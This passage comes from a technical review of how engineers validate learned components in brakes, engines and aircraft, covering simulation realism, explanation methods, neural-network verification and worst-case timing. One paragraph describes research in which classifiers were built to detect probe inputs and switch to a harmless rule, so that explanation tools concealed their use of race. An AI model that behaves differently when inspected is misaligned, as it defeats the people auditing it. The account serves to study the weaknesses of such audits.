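The frequencies f(x) are also part of the simulation. The brake calculation assumed that ice and full loads are unrelated, but families drive fully loaded cars to ski resorts. If ice and a full load coincide in one stop out of 250 instead of 2,500, the failure probability is ten times higher, and no simulator run would show it. Moss and colleagues stress that their figure for the runway detector depends largely on the assumed approach angles and distances, which they had not yet learned from flight records.

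The measured gap depends on what is being compared. Peak values on the brake-by-wire bench differed by only about 2 per cent from those in pure software, but neither test included a road. Safran's data on aircraft engines showed a clearer difference between simulated and real flights. The gap is often largest for cameras. Innes and Ramamoorthy consider rendered street scenes so different from photographs that crashes in a simulator that uses them may not correspond to real ones.

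Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore removed the images from the simulation. They ran the detector on real photographs, recorded which vehicles it missed, and trained a small network to predict the misses from each vehicle's type, its position and how much of it was hidden. In the simulator, this network replaces both the camera and the detector. On photographs held back from training, it gave a detected vehicle a higher detection score than a missed one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This makes it a better substitute than an average miss rate, but it leaves out much of what makes the real detector fail. They name weather, time of day and reflections from the road. The network also cannot produce false detections, so the simulated car never brakes for an obstacle that is not there.

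These omissions could change the crash probability by many orders of magnitude. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time and must miss 20 images in a row to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁴⁰. With an accuracy of 98 per cent, it is a million times higher. If one vehicle in 10,000 has a shape or colour that the detector never recognises, the misses are not independent, and the probability is at least one in 10,000. Their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the braking system also assumes this kind of independence between images of similar scenes. The estimate is valid for the simulation, but not as the crash rate of a real car.

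The engineers interviewed by Song and colleagues rated the credibility of simulators 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, behind only the two questions about neural driving software. One way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is to replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. Feng and colleagues put a car with real steering and brakes on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. A model built from driving data still controlled that traffic, and the same model supplied the "true" crash rates in their simulation experiments.

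Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the simulated approaches with a real aircraft and comparing the results. They would choose only approaches that are safe to fly, so the comparison would show how accurate the simulator is in fairly ordinary conditions. Many of the failures it predicts would occur in conditions too dangerous to check.

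## Can engineers check what a black-box model has learned?

A test or simulation run shows how a system behaves at one point, so engineers need some reason to believe that it behaves equally well between the points they have checked. With conventional software, they can look for that reason in the code. A neural network's code contains little besides multiplications and additions, so they have to look elsewhere.

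### What an assessor looks for

The brake controller may release the pressure at a wheel only if three conditions are met, one of which is that the speed sensor is working. An assessor can trace this requirement to the line of code that implements it and check whether the line tests all three conditions. The assessor can also start from the code, look for lines that match no requirement, and ask why they exist. If the controller works at 40 and at 60 km/h, and the code has no threshold between those speeds, the same calculation runs at 50 km/h.

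Tambon and colleagues explain why engineers cannot trace a requirement to a specific part of a learned model. A programmer turns rules into code, whereas a learning algorithm derives rules from examples, so the specification has to cover the data and the training as well as the code. Suppose a fault detector must report a drifting speed sensor. No particular weight in the network fulfils that requirement, because nearly every weight contributes to every answer. If the detector recognises drifts of 2 and 4 per cent, it will probably recognise one of 3 per cent, but nobody can point to the part of the network that guarantees it.

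The detector is a black box because its weights do not help a person predict its next answer, even though the team can print out every one of them.

### Dividing an answer among the signals

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For a fault detector, it is usually a list of scores showing how much each signal contributed to the output. Many methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players.

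Suppose a detector uses two signals, wheel speed and brake pressure, and gives a recording a fault score of 90. The score would be 10 with neither signal, 40 with wheel speed alone, and 20 with brake pressure alone. Wheel speed raises the score by 30 if it is added first and by 70 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50. Brake pressure raises the score by 10 if added first and by 50 if added second, so its Shapley value is 30. The two values sum to 80, the difference between the score with both signals and the score with neither.

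With n signals, the Shapley value of signal i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other signals, |S| is the number of signals in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those signals. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the signals in S come before signal i.

Each signal can be present or absent, so an exact calculation for n signals takes up to 2ⁿ evaluations of the model. For 24 signals, that is 16.8 million evaluations to explain one stretch of recording, or nearly five hours at 1,000 a second. For 40 signals, it would take 35 years. Some kinds of model, such as decision trees, allow shortcuts, but the usual methods for neural networks only approximate the values.

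Most networks also cannot run with a signal missing, so it has to be replaced with a baseline, such as zero, the signal's average or a value from another recording. This can create recordings that no car would produce, such as four locked wheels with no brake pressure. The training data contained nothing like them, yet the network's outputs for them enter the Shapley value. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), which targeted two popular explanation methods. They built classifiers that used race to make predictions about real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. The explanations then tended to show the harmless rule. Test engineers have no motive to do this, but a network's odd behaviour on impossible recordings could distort its explanations by accident.

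### Do the explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model really uses. One way to test this is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and see how much accuracy it loses. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to image classifiers. Several common methods, including integrated gradients, identified important pixels no better than a random choice. Only some methods that average many noisy explanations did better. Retraining is essential because a network may otherwise fail on an image with missing pixels merely because it has never seen one. The tests also showed that much of an image is redundant. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network was still right about 64 per cent of the time on ImageNet, compared with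 77 per cent for whole images.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever it has learned, and compared the explanations before and after. Some methods passed, but the pictures from guided backpropagation, a widely used method at the time, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Such a picture may look plausible, but it reflects the outlines in the image more than it reflects the network.

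Different explanation methods can also contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had come across conflicting explanations in their work. They had no agreed way to settle such conflicts and often relied on a favourite method. This makes the explanations a poor basis for a safety argument, since a team could choose the one that makes its detector look sensible.

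Validation teams most need to know whether explanations help people find errors. Sometimes they clearly do. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag printed on many of the horse photographs. The mistake is obvious to anyone who sees the tag highlighted in the explanation.

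Controlled studies are less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave people models with known defects, along with explanations of the models' answers. The explanations could reveal that a model relied on an image's background, but participants failed to identify defective models from them and mostly judged by the answers. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), also by Adebayo and colleagues, tested the case where the user does not know which false clue to look for. The explanation methods worked badly in this case, especially for clues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur. Some also indicated a false clue that the model was not using.

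Most of the errors that matter on the brake bench are of this hard kind. If a detector has learned the electrical noise of the second control unit, an explanation may correctly show that the left front wheel speed was important, but it would show the same if the detector had detected a real drift in that signal. If the script injects every fault 30 seconds into the run, an explanation that highlights this moment cannot show whether the detector relied on the fault or on its timing. An engineer who suspects the timing can change the injection time and see whether the accuracy drops. This is a much more direct test than an explanation, so explanations are more useful for suggesting such experiments than for replacing them.

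### An explained fault detector for test recordings

In a March 2026 paper, Abboush and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a fault detector for HIL recordings. They recorded virtual drives on a highway, in a city and through lane changes, some driven by a person and some automatic. They injected faults into the sensors for the accelerator pedal, steering wheel angle and engine speed. The detector has to identify from 24 signals which one or two of these sensors are faulty, if any. It was right in 97.4 per cent of test cases, compared with 74.5 per cent for the best of three simpler networks.

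The importance scores changed with the method and the baseline. Engine power and the temperature behind the compressor stood out with a baseline of zero, while the target acceleration and the air-fuel ratio at the catalytic converter stood out with a random baseline. The paper also reports that a zero baseline tended to exaggerate the scores, while a mean baseline smoothed them. This is odd because the team had standardised the signals, which normally sets every signal's mean to zero and should make these two baselines almost identical. The formula given for one of the methods also multiplies each contribution by a factor that is not in Shapley's definition, so scores calculated that way would no longer add up to the difference they are meant to divide.

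The team then kept the ten signals with the highest scores and retrained the network. Training time fell from 6.4 hours to 1.5, and the error rate rose from 2.6 to 4.4 per cent. The ten signals evidently carry most of the information. But many engine signals are correlated, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed without a comparison against ten randomly chosen signals. Abboush and colleagues call the result a white-box model, although it is the same kind of network with fewer inputs.

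A more serious problem is that none of the 24 signals measures steering, yet the detector located 88 per cent of the faults that affected only the steering sensor. It might have done so legitimately, because a driver reacts when a car steers badly and the engine signals would show the reaction. It might also have recognised the individual test drives, helped by the fuel level, which is one of the signals. According to the listed settings, the fault-locating detector uses windows of 500 measurements that start ten measurements apart, so neighbouring windows share 98 per cent of their data. The team cut these windows before dividing them into training and test sets.

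A high importance score for engine power is compatible with both possibilities, so importance scores cannot decide between them. Testing the network on whole drives not used in training would help considerably. The study also did not measure whether the explanations helped engineers find the cause of a fault, which would be their purpose on a real test bench.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that explanations of this kind address the wrong problem. An explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because it would then be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which ones. This objection is especially strong for rare failures.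 An explanation could agree with a fault detector on 9,999 recordings out of 10,000 and differ on the only one that contains a fault.

Rudin also disputes that a readable model must be less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful quantities and have been carefully prepared. In one of her examples, a list of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as a commercial program that may use more than 130 pieces of information.

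The best recent engineering example is the fuzzy tree by Henry and colleagues, which predicts how many flights a jet engine has left. It uses 13 sensor readings, averaged over the cruising part of each flight. "Fuzzy" means that a reading can belong to two categories at once, so a temperature might be 70 per cent high and 30 per cent medium. Under a typical rule, the compressor that feeds the combustion chamber has lost a very small amount of efficiency if the temperature behind it is high, the pressure in the outer air duct is low and the pressure after the combustion chamber is medium.

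Each such rule applies to the degree that its conditions hold. If they hold to 70, 100 and 50 per cent, the rule gets a weight of 0.7 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.35. The weights of all the rules in a group add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the rules' outputs. A group has 27 rules, but at most eight apply at any moment, so a mechanic could follow the calculation by hand.

The tree first estimates the condition of the engine's parts, then the damage to each component and each of the two shafts, and finally the remaining life. Splitting the problem this way requires 411 rules, while a single set of rules for all 13 sensors, with three categories per sensor, would need about 1.6 million. Henry and colleagues also fixed the rules for the parts before they trained the upper levels. Otherwise the training could have turned "compressor damage" into a number that improves the forecast but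 no longer describes the compressor.

The table compares the tree with opaque models from earlier papers. The typical error is in flights.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree, all kinds of failure | 333 | 11.5 |
| Fuzzy tree, only engines in which all parts wear | 333 | 8.4 |
| Small neural network | 10,631 | 8.2 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 169,401 | 7.3 |
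| First convolutional network | 1.03 million | 12.5 |
| Second convolutional network | 4.09 million | 6.2 |

Henry and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the studies used different engines, inputs and limits on the predicted life. The fairest comparison is between the tree's first row and the small neural network, where the tree's error is 40 per cent larger. To measure directly how much accuracy is lost by keeping the model readable, Henry and colleagues let the training adjust the component level as well. On engines in which all parts wear, that lowered the error from 8.1 to 6.8 flights. Comparing the two versions engine by engine gave a difference of 2.1 flights, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 3.3.

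Making the model readable reduced its accuracy slightly here, contrary to Rudin's general expectation, but it lets an assessor see where the tree is weak. The tree overestimated the remaining life of engines with only a worn fan, and for those engines the damage index rose only part of the way and then levelled off. A neural network would have given an equally wrong number without any such sign. The assessor would still have to know that the levelling-off is a warning, since a fan with moderate damage could look the same.

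Readable rules can also be wrong. The tree is built so that it always obeys the rule that an engine with a failed component has no flights left. But the rule refers to the estimated damage, so it has no effect when the sensors do not show the failure. Of the ten properties of engine parts that the tree estimates, Henry and colleagues consider only three reliable enough for diagnosis and another three marginal.

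Brake recordings are harder to analyze with a readable model than engine averages, because a raw recording contains thousands of measurements that mean little individually. Engineers would first have to condense it into quantities such as the delay between pressing the pedal and the rise in brake pressure. If those quantities leave out important information, a readable model will miss it.

### Is a good test record enough?

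Many people object that people routinely rely on things they cannot explain. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes this argument with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because trials showed that patients got better. Plausible theories about how a treatment works, by contrast, have often misled doctors. On this view, an opaque model that has passed a rigorous test is preferable to a readable one that performs worse.

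The objection is convincing for much of the work on a test bench. A team can inject the 299 sensor faults needed to demonstrate a detection rate of 99 per cent, using control units that were not used to develop the detector. If the detector catches them all, an explanation would add little. A readable detector that caught only 280 would be a worse choice.

But London's argument applies only when outcomes can be counted. A drug trial can include thousands of patients, many of whom would be ill without the drug. Testing will not produce enough examples of a dangerous brake failure that occurs once in 100 million hours, as the zero-failure bound shows, or enough recordings of a kind of fault that nobody has thought to inject. In these cases, no test record could substitute for an explanation.

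An explanation does not replace the missing record either. Someone who reads a rule learns what the model will do under given conditions, but not how often those conditions occur or whether the rule suits them. An explanation can, however, justify greater confidence in the model before testing. In the conservative Bayesian calculation for the brake controller, a prior of 90 per cent cut the necessary testing to a quarter. Experts who can read a model have better grounds for such a figure than those who cannot, but how much better is unknown because hardly anyone has checked such judgements against later failures.

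### What a verifier proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. The property that researchers most often try to prove about a network is local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the answer. Let x₀ be a recording that a fault detector assigns to class k, and let fⱼ(x) be its score for class j. The detector is robust at x₀ with tolerance ε if

fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other class j and every x in which no measurement differs from x₀ by more than ε.

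If ε corresponds to 0.1 km/h of wheel speed, a proof covers every pattern of sensor noise up to that size, which no number of test runs could do. If the property is false, the verifier can return a counterexample, a recording within the tolerance for which the model gives a different answer.

A proof of robustness does not show that the detector's answer is right. If the detector mistakes a faulty recording for a healthy one, the proof shows only that it will make that mistake consistently. The proof also covers only inputs close to one recording. Even for a model with ten inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.05 around one point covers only one ten-billionth of the possible input combinations. Most of the rest may never occur in practice, but the gaps between tested recordings are much wider than the regions these proofs cover.

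### Why exact checking is hard

In many networks, each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

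Verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output instead of trying every case. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the output must stay below 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. The verifier then splits the range of x at zero. On each side, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1 and the proof is complete. This approach, called branch and bound, works well if a few splits are enough, but each further split can double the number of cases.

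Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a network has a counterexample to a stated property is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. A clause joins three variables or their opposites with "or", as in "A or not B or C".

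To translate the formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" fails only if A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0. The neuron ReLU(B − A − C) gives 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of such neurons, one per clause, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Because the inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second zero.

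The latest international competition for neural network verifiers includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, because their correct answers are known in advance. A network needs only 700 neurons to encode a formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a verifier may still be able to handle the networks engineers actually build. The competition is the best evidence of whether it can.

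### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks ranging from about 100 adjustable parameters to 138 million. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent). It proved that the network had the specified property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The problems include ten properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have 300 neurons each. The competition allows 116 seconds for each of these problems, whereas some took days and others never finished when researchers first attempted them in 2017.

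The 94 per cent depends on which problems were chosen, so it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a manufacturer's own network. Almost a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Problems entered the main track only if at least half of the participating teams voted for them. The network with 138 million parameters, an image classifier, appears in just 18 problems, and in the easiest of these only one pixel may change. However, organisers had removed the easy cases from several problem sets beforehand.

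Six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify give a better indication of what proofs achieve. Ladner and colleagues report results for 10,000 images per network, with 1,000 seconds for each image. The table shows the larger network for each setting. The permitted change applies to every pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Images | Permitted change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Unfinished |
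|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 2 | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 8 | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 1 | 42% | 28% | 4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of the small photographs correctly, so making these networks provable greatly reduced their accuracy. A change of 8 in 255 is barely visible. A brake manufacturer would not accept a fault detector that is right 58 per cent of the time, even if 35 per cent of its answers came with a proof.

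Verifiers are also programs that contain errors. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample that they could not back up. The winner had one such case, and the fourth-place program had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers had the AI model Claude write it over two months. The organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

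Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round every result, and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order. If two scores are almost equal, the network's answer in the car can therefore differ from its answer in the proof. The competition handles this by specifying which software evaluates the counterexamples, but a manufacturer would have to repeat the analysis for the processor it installs.

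### Requirements that nobody can write down

A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove. To prove that a system recognises pedestrians, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian, including one who is half hidden by a van, wears a raincoat or pushes a bicycle. Engineers use learning for this task because nobody can write such a formula, even though people can recognise a pedestrian. If the formula existed, the car could use it directly instead of a neural network.

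Researchers therefore start from particular images. In the competition's object-detection problems, the network has already found an object in a picture, and the verifier has to show that the network will still find it after any small change to the pixels. Such a proof does not show that the network will detect a pedestrian in a different picture. Other problems use physical changes, such as a movement of the camera, but the movements are tiny, for instance 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

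A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate pictures. In one set of problems, this generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier has to show that the distance estimated from the picture is close to the chosen one. This makes it possible to express "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" in numbers. But the proof holds only for pictures the generator can draw, so it does not cover a white truck in snow if the generator cannot draw one.

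It is easier to write requirements for networks that work with physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can require them not to advise a left turn when the other aircraft is in a certain region. The aerospace company Collins contributed three networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. Some of their requirements are that the prediction must change in a particular direction as a reading rises, and others are that it must lie within a given range for certain inputs.

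The brake team could write similar requirements for its fault detector. For example, if three wheel-speed sensors read 80 km/h and the fourth reads zero for half a second while there is no brake pressure, the detector must not classify the recording as healthy. A short script could check for the same pattern, so proving that the detector meets this requirement mainly shows that it is consistent with what engineers already know. The team wants a learned detector to find faults that no one has described in a script, and it has no requirements to prove for those faults.

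The fuzzy tree could make such proofs easier, because its calculations consist of a few hundred simple pieces. Henry and colleagues name several properties that a solver might confirm, for example that the predicted life never rises when the estimated damage rises, but they have not run a solver.

### Proofs about conventional code

It has recently become easier to prove properties of ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs concern the compiled code that a processor runs, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and some libraries had to be repaired before the proof could succeed. Earlier projects of this type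 took years of expert work. For example, proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took about 20 person-years.

The proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). No person will read them or needs to, because a comparatively small program checks every step. People do need to read the statement at the top, which sets out what has been proved. As summarised in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026), it covers 239 test programs that call the libraries. Each program ends normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

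That is far more than testing could establish, and the proof was possible because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program. A similar proof for the brake controller would rule out one class of dangerous faults, such as the program crashing during an emergency stop, but it would not show that the brake slows the car. To prove that, someone has to write down what the controller should do as a precise requirement, like the release rule with its three conditions.

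*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells formal verification, argues that writing the specification becomes the bottleneck as AI makes proofs easier to produce. A checked proof applies only to the model and requirements that went into it. If the brake team forgets to require a healthy speed sensor, a proof can show that the program meets its specification even though the program does the wrong thing.

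Engineers could apply the same techniques to the program that runs a neural network. They could then prove that the fault detector returns an answer for every recording it receives, but the answer might still be "healthy" for a brake that is about to fail.

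## Can validation keep up with systems that run in real time?

A proof that a fault detector returns an answer for every recording does not show how long the answer will take. Delay rarely matters on a test bench, where an engineer can read the diagnosis an hour later. In a moving car, however, a correct diagnosis is useless if it arrives after the wheels have locked.

Time constrains validation in two ways. Each test on a bench with real hardware takes as long as the same drive would on the road, and a computer in the car has only a few milliseconds to make each decision.

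### Four years on one bench

If the simulated car on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench ran at twice real time, the real controller would be reacting to wheels that slowed down twice as fast as they could on any road.

Runs also cannot be very short. The jerking caused by lost accelerator-pedal data began only after 75 seconds, so a one-minute run would have missed it. If each run takes two minutes, testing all 1,048,576 combinations of the ten brake factors would take about four years on one bench running continuously.

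Published campaigns are much smaller. In one run by Abboush and colleagues, two faults injected after 170 seconds disturbed the car until about 330 seconds into the run. If every run lasted 330 seconds, all 50 of their recordings would take less than five hours. But their bench gives access to about 15 sensor and actuator signals. Testing every pair of signals, with nine possible kinds of fault in each signal, would require 8,505 combinations. Running each combination once on a single route would take 32 days.

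The recordings also take up storage space. A two-minute run with 300 signals, each measured a thousand times a second, produces 36 million values, or 144 megabytes at four bytes each. The full set of brake combinations would fill about 150 terabytes. Cameras add much more data. The automated-driving test bench in *FaultGene* (2026) can send three 720p camera streams to the driving computer, each at ten images a second, or about 300 gigabytes an hour in total before compression.

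A bench that finishes a run every two minutes produces 720 recordings a day, and a backlog builds up unless the analysis keeps pace on average. One benefit of checking the requirements first and passing only the violations to a learned model, as Abboush and colleagues do, is that the model has fewer recordings to analyse. Slow methods, such as exact Shapley values, which take nearly five hours per stretch of recording, are practical for only a few of the violations.

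### More benches or no bench

A hundred benches would finish the four-year campaign in 15 days. But each bench needs its own simulator and control unit, and control units can be hard to get during development. *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (2026) lists scarce hardware and long lead times as constraints on car software. Benches also differ in their wiring and electrical noise. If each bench runs only one kind of fault, a detector can learn to recognise the bench instead of the fault, so the team should run every kind of fault on every bench. Adding benches also doesn't shorten a single long test, such as running a seal for the 2,000 hours it takes to wear out.

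In pure simulation, if one processor core can complete a two-minute run in 12 seconds, a thousand cores can test all the brake combinations in three and a half hours. Pure simulation loses some realism, and how much depends on what the team wants to learn.

*Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) tested a controller that learns over successive laps to make a car drift, in desktop simulation and on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench. In both tests the car first held a drift on the tenth lap, for 0.30 seconds in the simulation and 0.35 on the bench. By the twelfth lap the drift lasted 0.60 seconds in both. The results agree well, as the initial difference of 0.05 seconds is a single control period. But both tests used the same model of the car and its tyres, so the agreement does not show that a real car would behave the same way. Even on the bench, the controller ran on a Windows PC rather than a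 car's control unit.

A virtual control unit comes closer to the real one, because it runs the real program on a simulated processor. In the project on virtual twins, a generative AI model writes the code for the simulated processor, and the team compares the processor's behaviour with that of a trusted simulator, instruction by instruction. If they match, the simulated processor computes the right results, but it may still take the wrong amount of time.

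The brake team could therefore search widely in software and repeat some of the tests on the bench, where the 2,783 runs that cover all four-way combinations would take less than four days. The team would also need the bench to check whether the program meets its deadlines, since that depends on the real processor.

### Average time and worst-case time

Suppose the brake controller runs a calculation every 10 milliseconds (ms) that takes at most 6 ms. The team adds a runtime monitor, a check that runs alongside the controller and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. The monitor takes 2 ms on average and 5 ms at worst. A test that reports average times would show at least 2 ms to spare in each cycle. In the worst case, the two programs together take 11 ms and miss the 10 ms deadline.

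Missed deadlines can happen often even if they are rare per cycle. If the controller always uses its full 6 ms of a 10 ms cycle, and the monitor needs more than the remaining 4 ms once in a million cycles, the car misses a deadline about every 2.8 hours of driving.

The consequences of a late command depend on the design. The drift bench keeps applying the previous command when a new one is late. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 cm in one 10 ms cycle, so repeating a brake command once is usually harmless. Several late commands in a row are more dangerous, and they are most likely when the computer is busiest, which could be during an emergency stop.

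The team could instead give the controller priority and let the monitor use the time left over. At least 4 ms remain in every cycle, so the monitor always finishes by the end of the second cycle. The controller then meets all its deadlines, but the monitor's warning may come up to 17 ms after the cycle began, and the monitor may be able to check only every other cycle.

All of this assumes that the figures of 6 and 5 ms are right. The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest time it can take on given hardware. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, distinguish the true value, which may be impossible to know, from two estimates. One is the longest time observed in tests, which is never above the true value but may be below it, because the tests may not include the worst case. Engineers therefore add a safety margin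 or extrapolate from the slowest runs. The other is an upper bound that static analysis calculates from a model of the code and the processor. This bound is safe if the model is right, but on modern processors it can be far above anything observed.

Measurement alone gives weak guarantees about timing. If a monitor finishes within 4 ms in all of 50,000 independent test cycles, the zero-failure bound gives 95 per cent confidence only that it overruns less than once in about 16,700 cycles. At 100 cycles a second, it could still overrun about once every 2.8 minutes.

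### Why the worst case is hard to bound

Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose a program reads 10,000 values on a processor that runs a billion cycles a second, and each read takes 4 cycles from the cache or 200 from main memory. The same code, computing the same answer, spends 0.04 ms on reading if all the values are in the cache and 2 ms if none are.

For a single-core processor, established methods can calculate how many reads will miss the cache. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) explains that these methods are not enough when several cores share a cache, because a program on one core can push out data that another core is about to use. The analysis then has to account for everything the other cores might be doing.

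Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks, add further delays. *RTGPU* (2025) reports that urgent work cannot interrupt a memory transfer between the main processor and the GPU, and that programs running on the GPU at the same time slow each other down by varying amounts. Running one network at a time makes the timing more predictable but wastes capacity. *DARIS* (2025) predicts each network's running time from its recent history instead of using cautious worst-case figures. This method is meant for systems that can tolerate an occasional late answer, so it would not suit a brake controller.

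Timing analysis is easier for many neural networks because their fixed order of calculations, which makes code coverage useless, leaves few paths to consider. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, use this property to turn trained networks into simple C code for aircraft computers. For one image network, static analysis gave a bound on the running time of 29 billion processor cycles. Dividing the work among four cores lowered this bound by only 8 per cent, because two layers that account for 83 per cent of it could not run in parallel.

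An aircraft maker could not use even this bound. The analysis tool does not support the chip the team ran the code on, so they calculated the bound for a different chip and could not compare it with their measurements. They added a margin for delays between cores but did not study the exact size of those delays. In ten measurements on the real chip, one layer usually took about 500,000 cycles but once took far longer, which fewer measurements could easily have missed. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues also write that aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators such as GPUs, so the large networks common in other fields may run too slowly for use in aircraft.

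### What recent measurements show

In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how long five image classifiers take on a workstation GPU while other programs keep the main processor and disk busy. They ran each network 50,000 times. One had a median time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took almost 100 ms. A single stall of that length adds only 0.002 ms to the average over 50,000 runs, so a report of average times would hide it. The stall occurred even though the program that started each calculation had its own processor core. That program still shared memory, drivers and parts of the operating system with the other programs.

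One remedy is to start the loop once and then keep it entirely on the GPU. The difference between the fastest and slowest runs then stayed below 0.1 ms for all five networks. On a system that takes camera images and shows them on a screen, the variation fell from 4.8 to 0.7 ms. Some interference remains because programs on the same GPU still compete for its memory.

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) describes a test in which a network on a small embedded computer had 100 ms to process each image, with other work added to the main processor. The table shows the network's run times when it ran on the main processor. One run in 100 takes longer than the time in the last column.

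| Other work | Average time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor load of 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| Processor load of 50% | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| Processor load of 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Processor, memory, disk and Bluetooth | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

At 25 per cent load, the network used a third of its time budget on average, but at ten images a second it would miss its deadline at least once every ten seconds or so. Its outputs hardly changed under any load, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On the same computer's GPU, the network took about 10.6 ms under every load. The two versions also used different software and number formats, so the GPU may not account for all of the difference.

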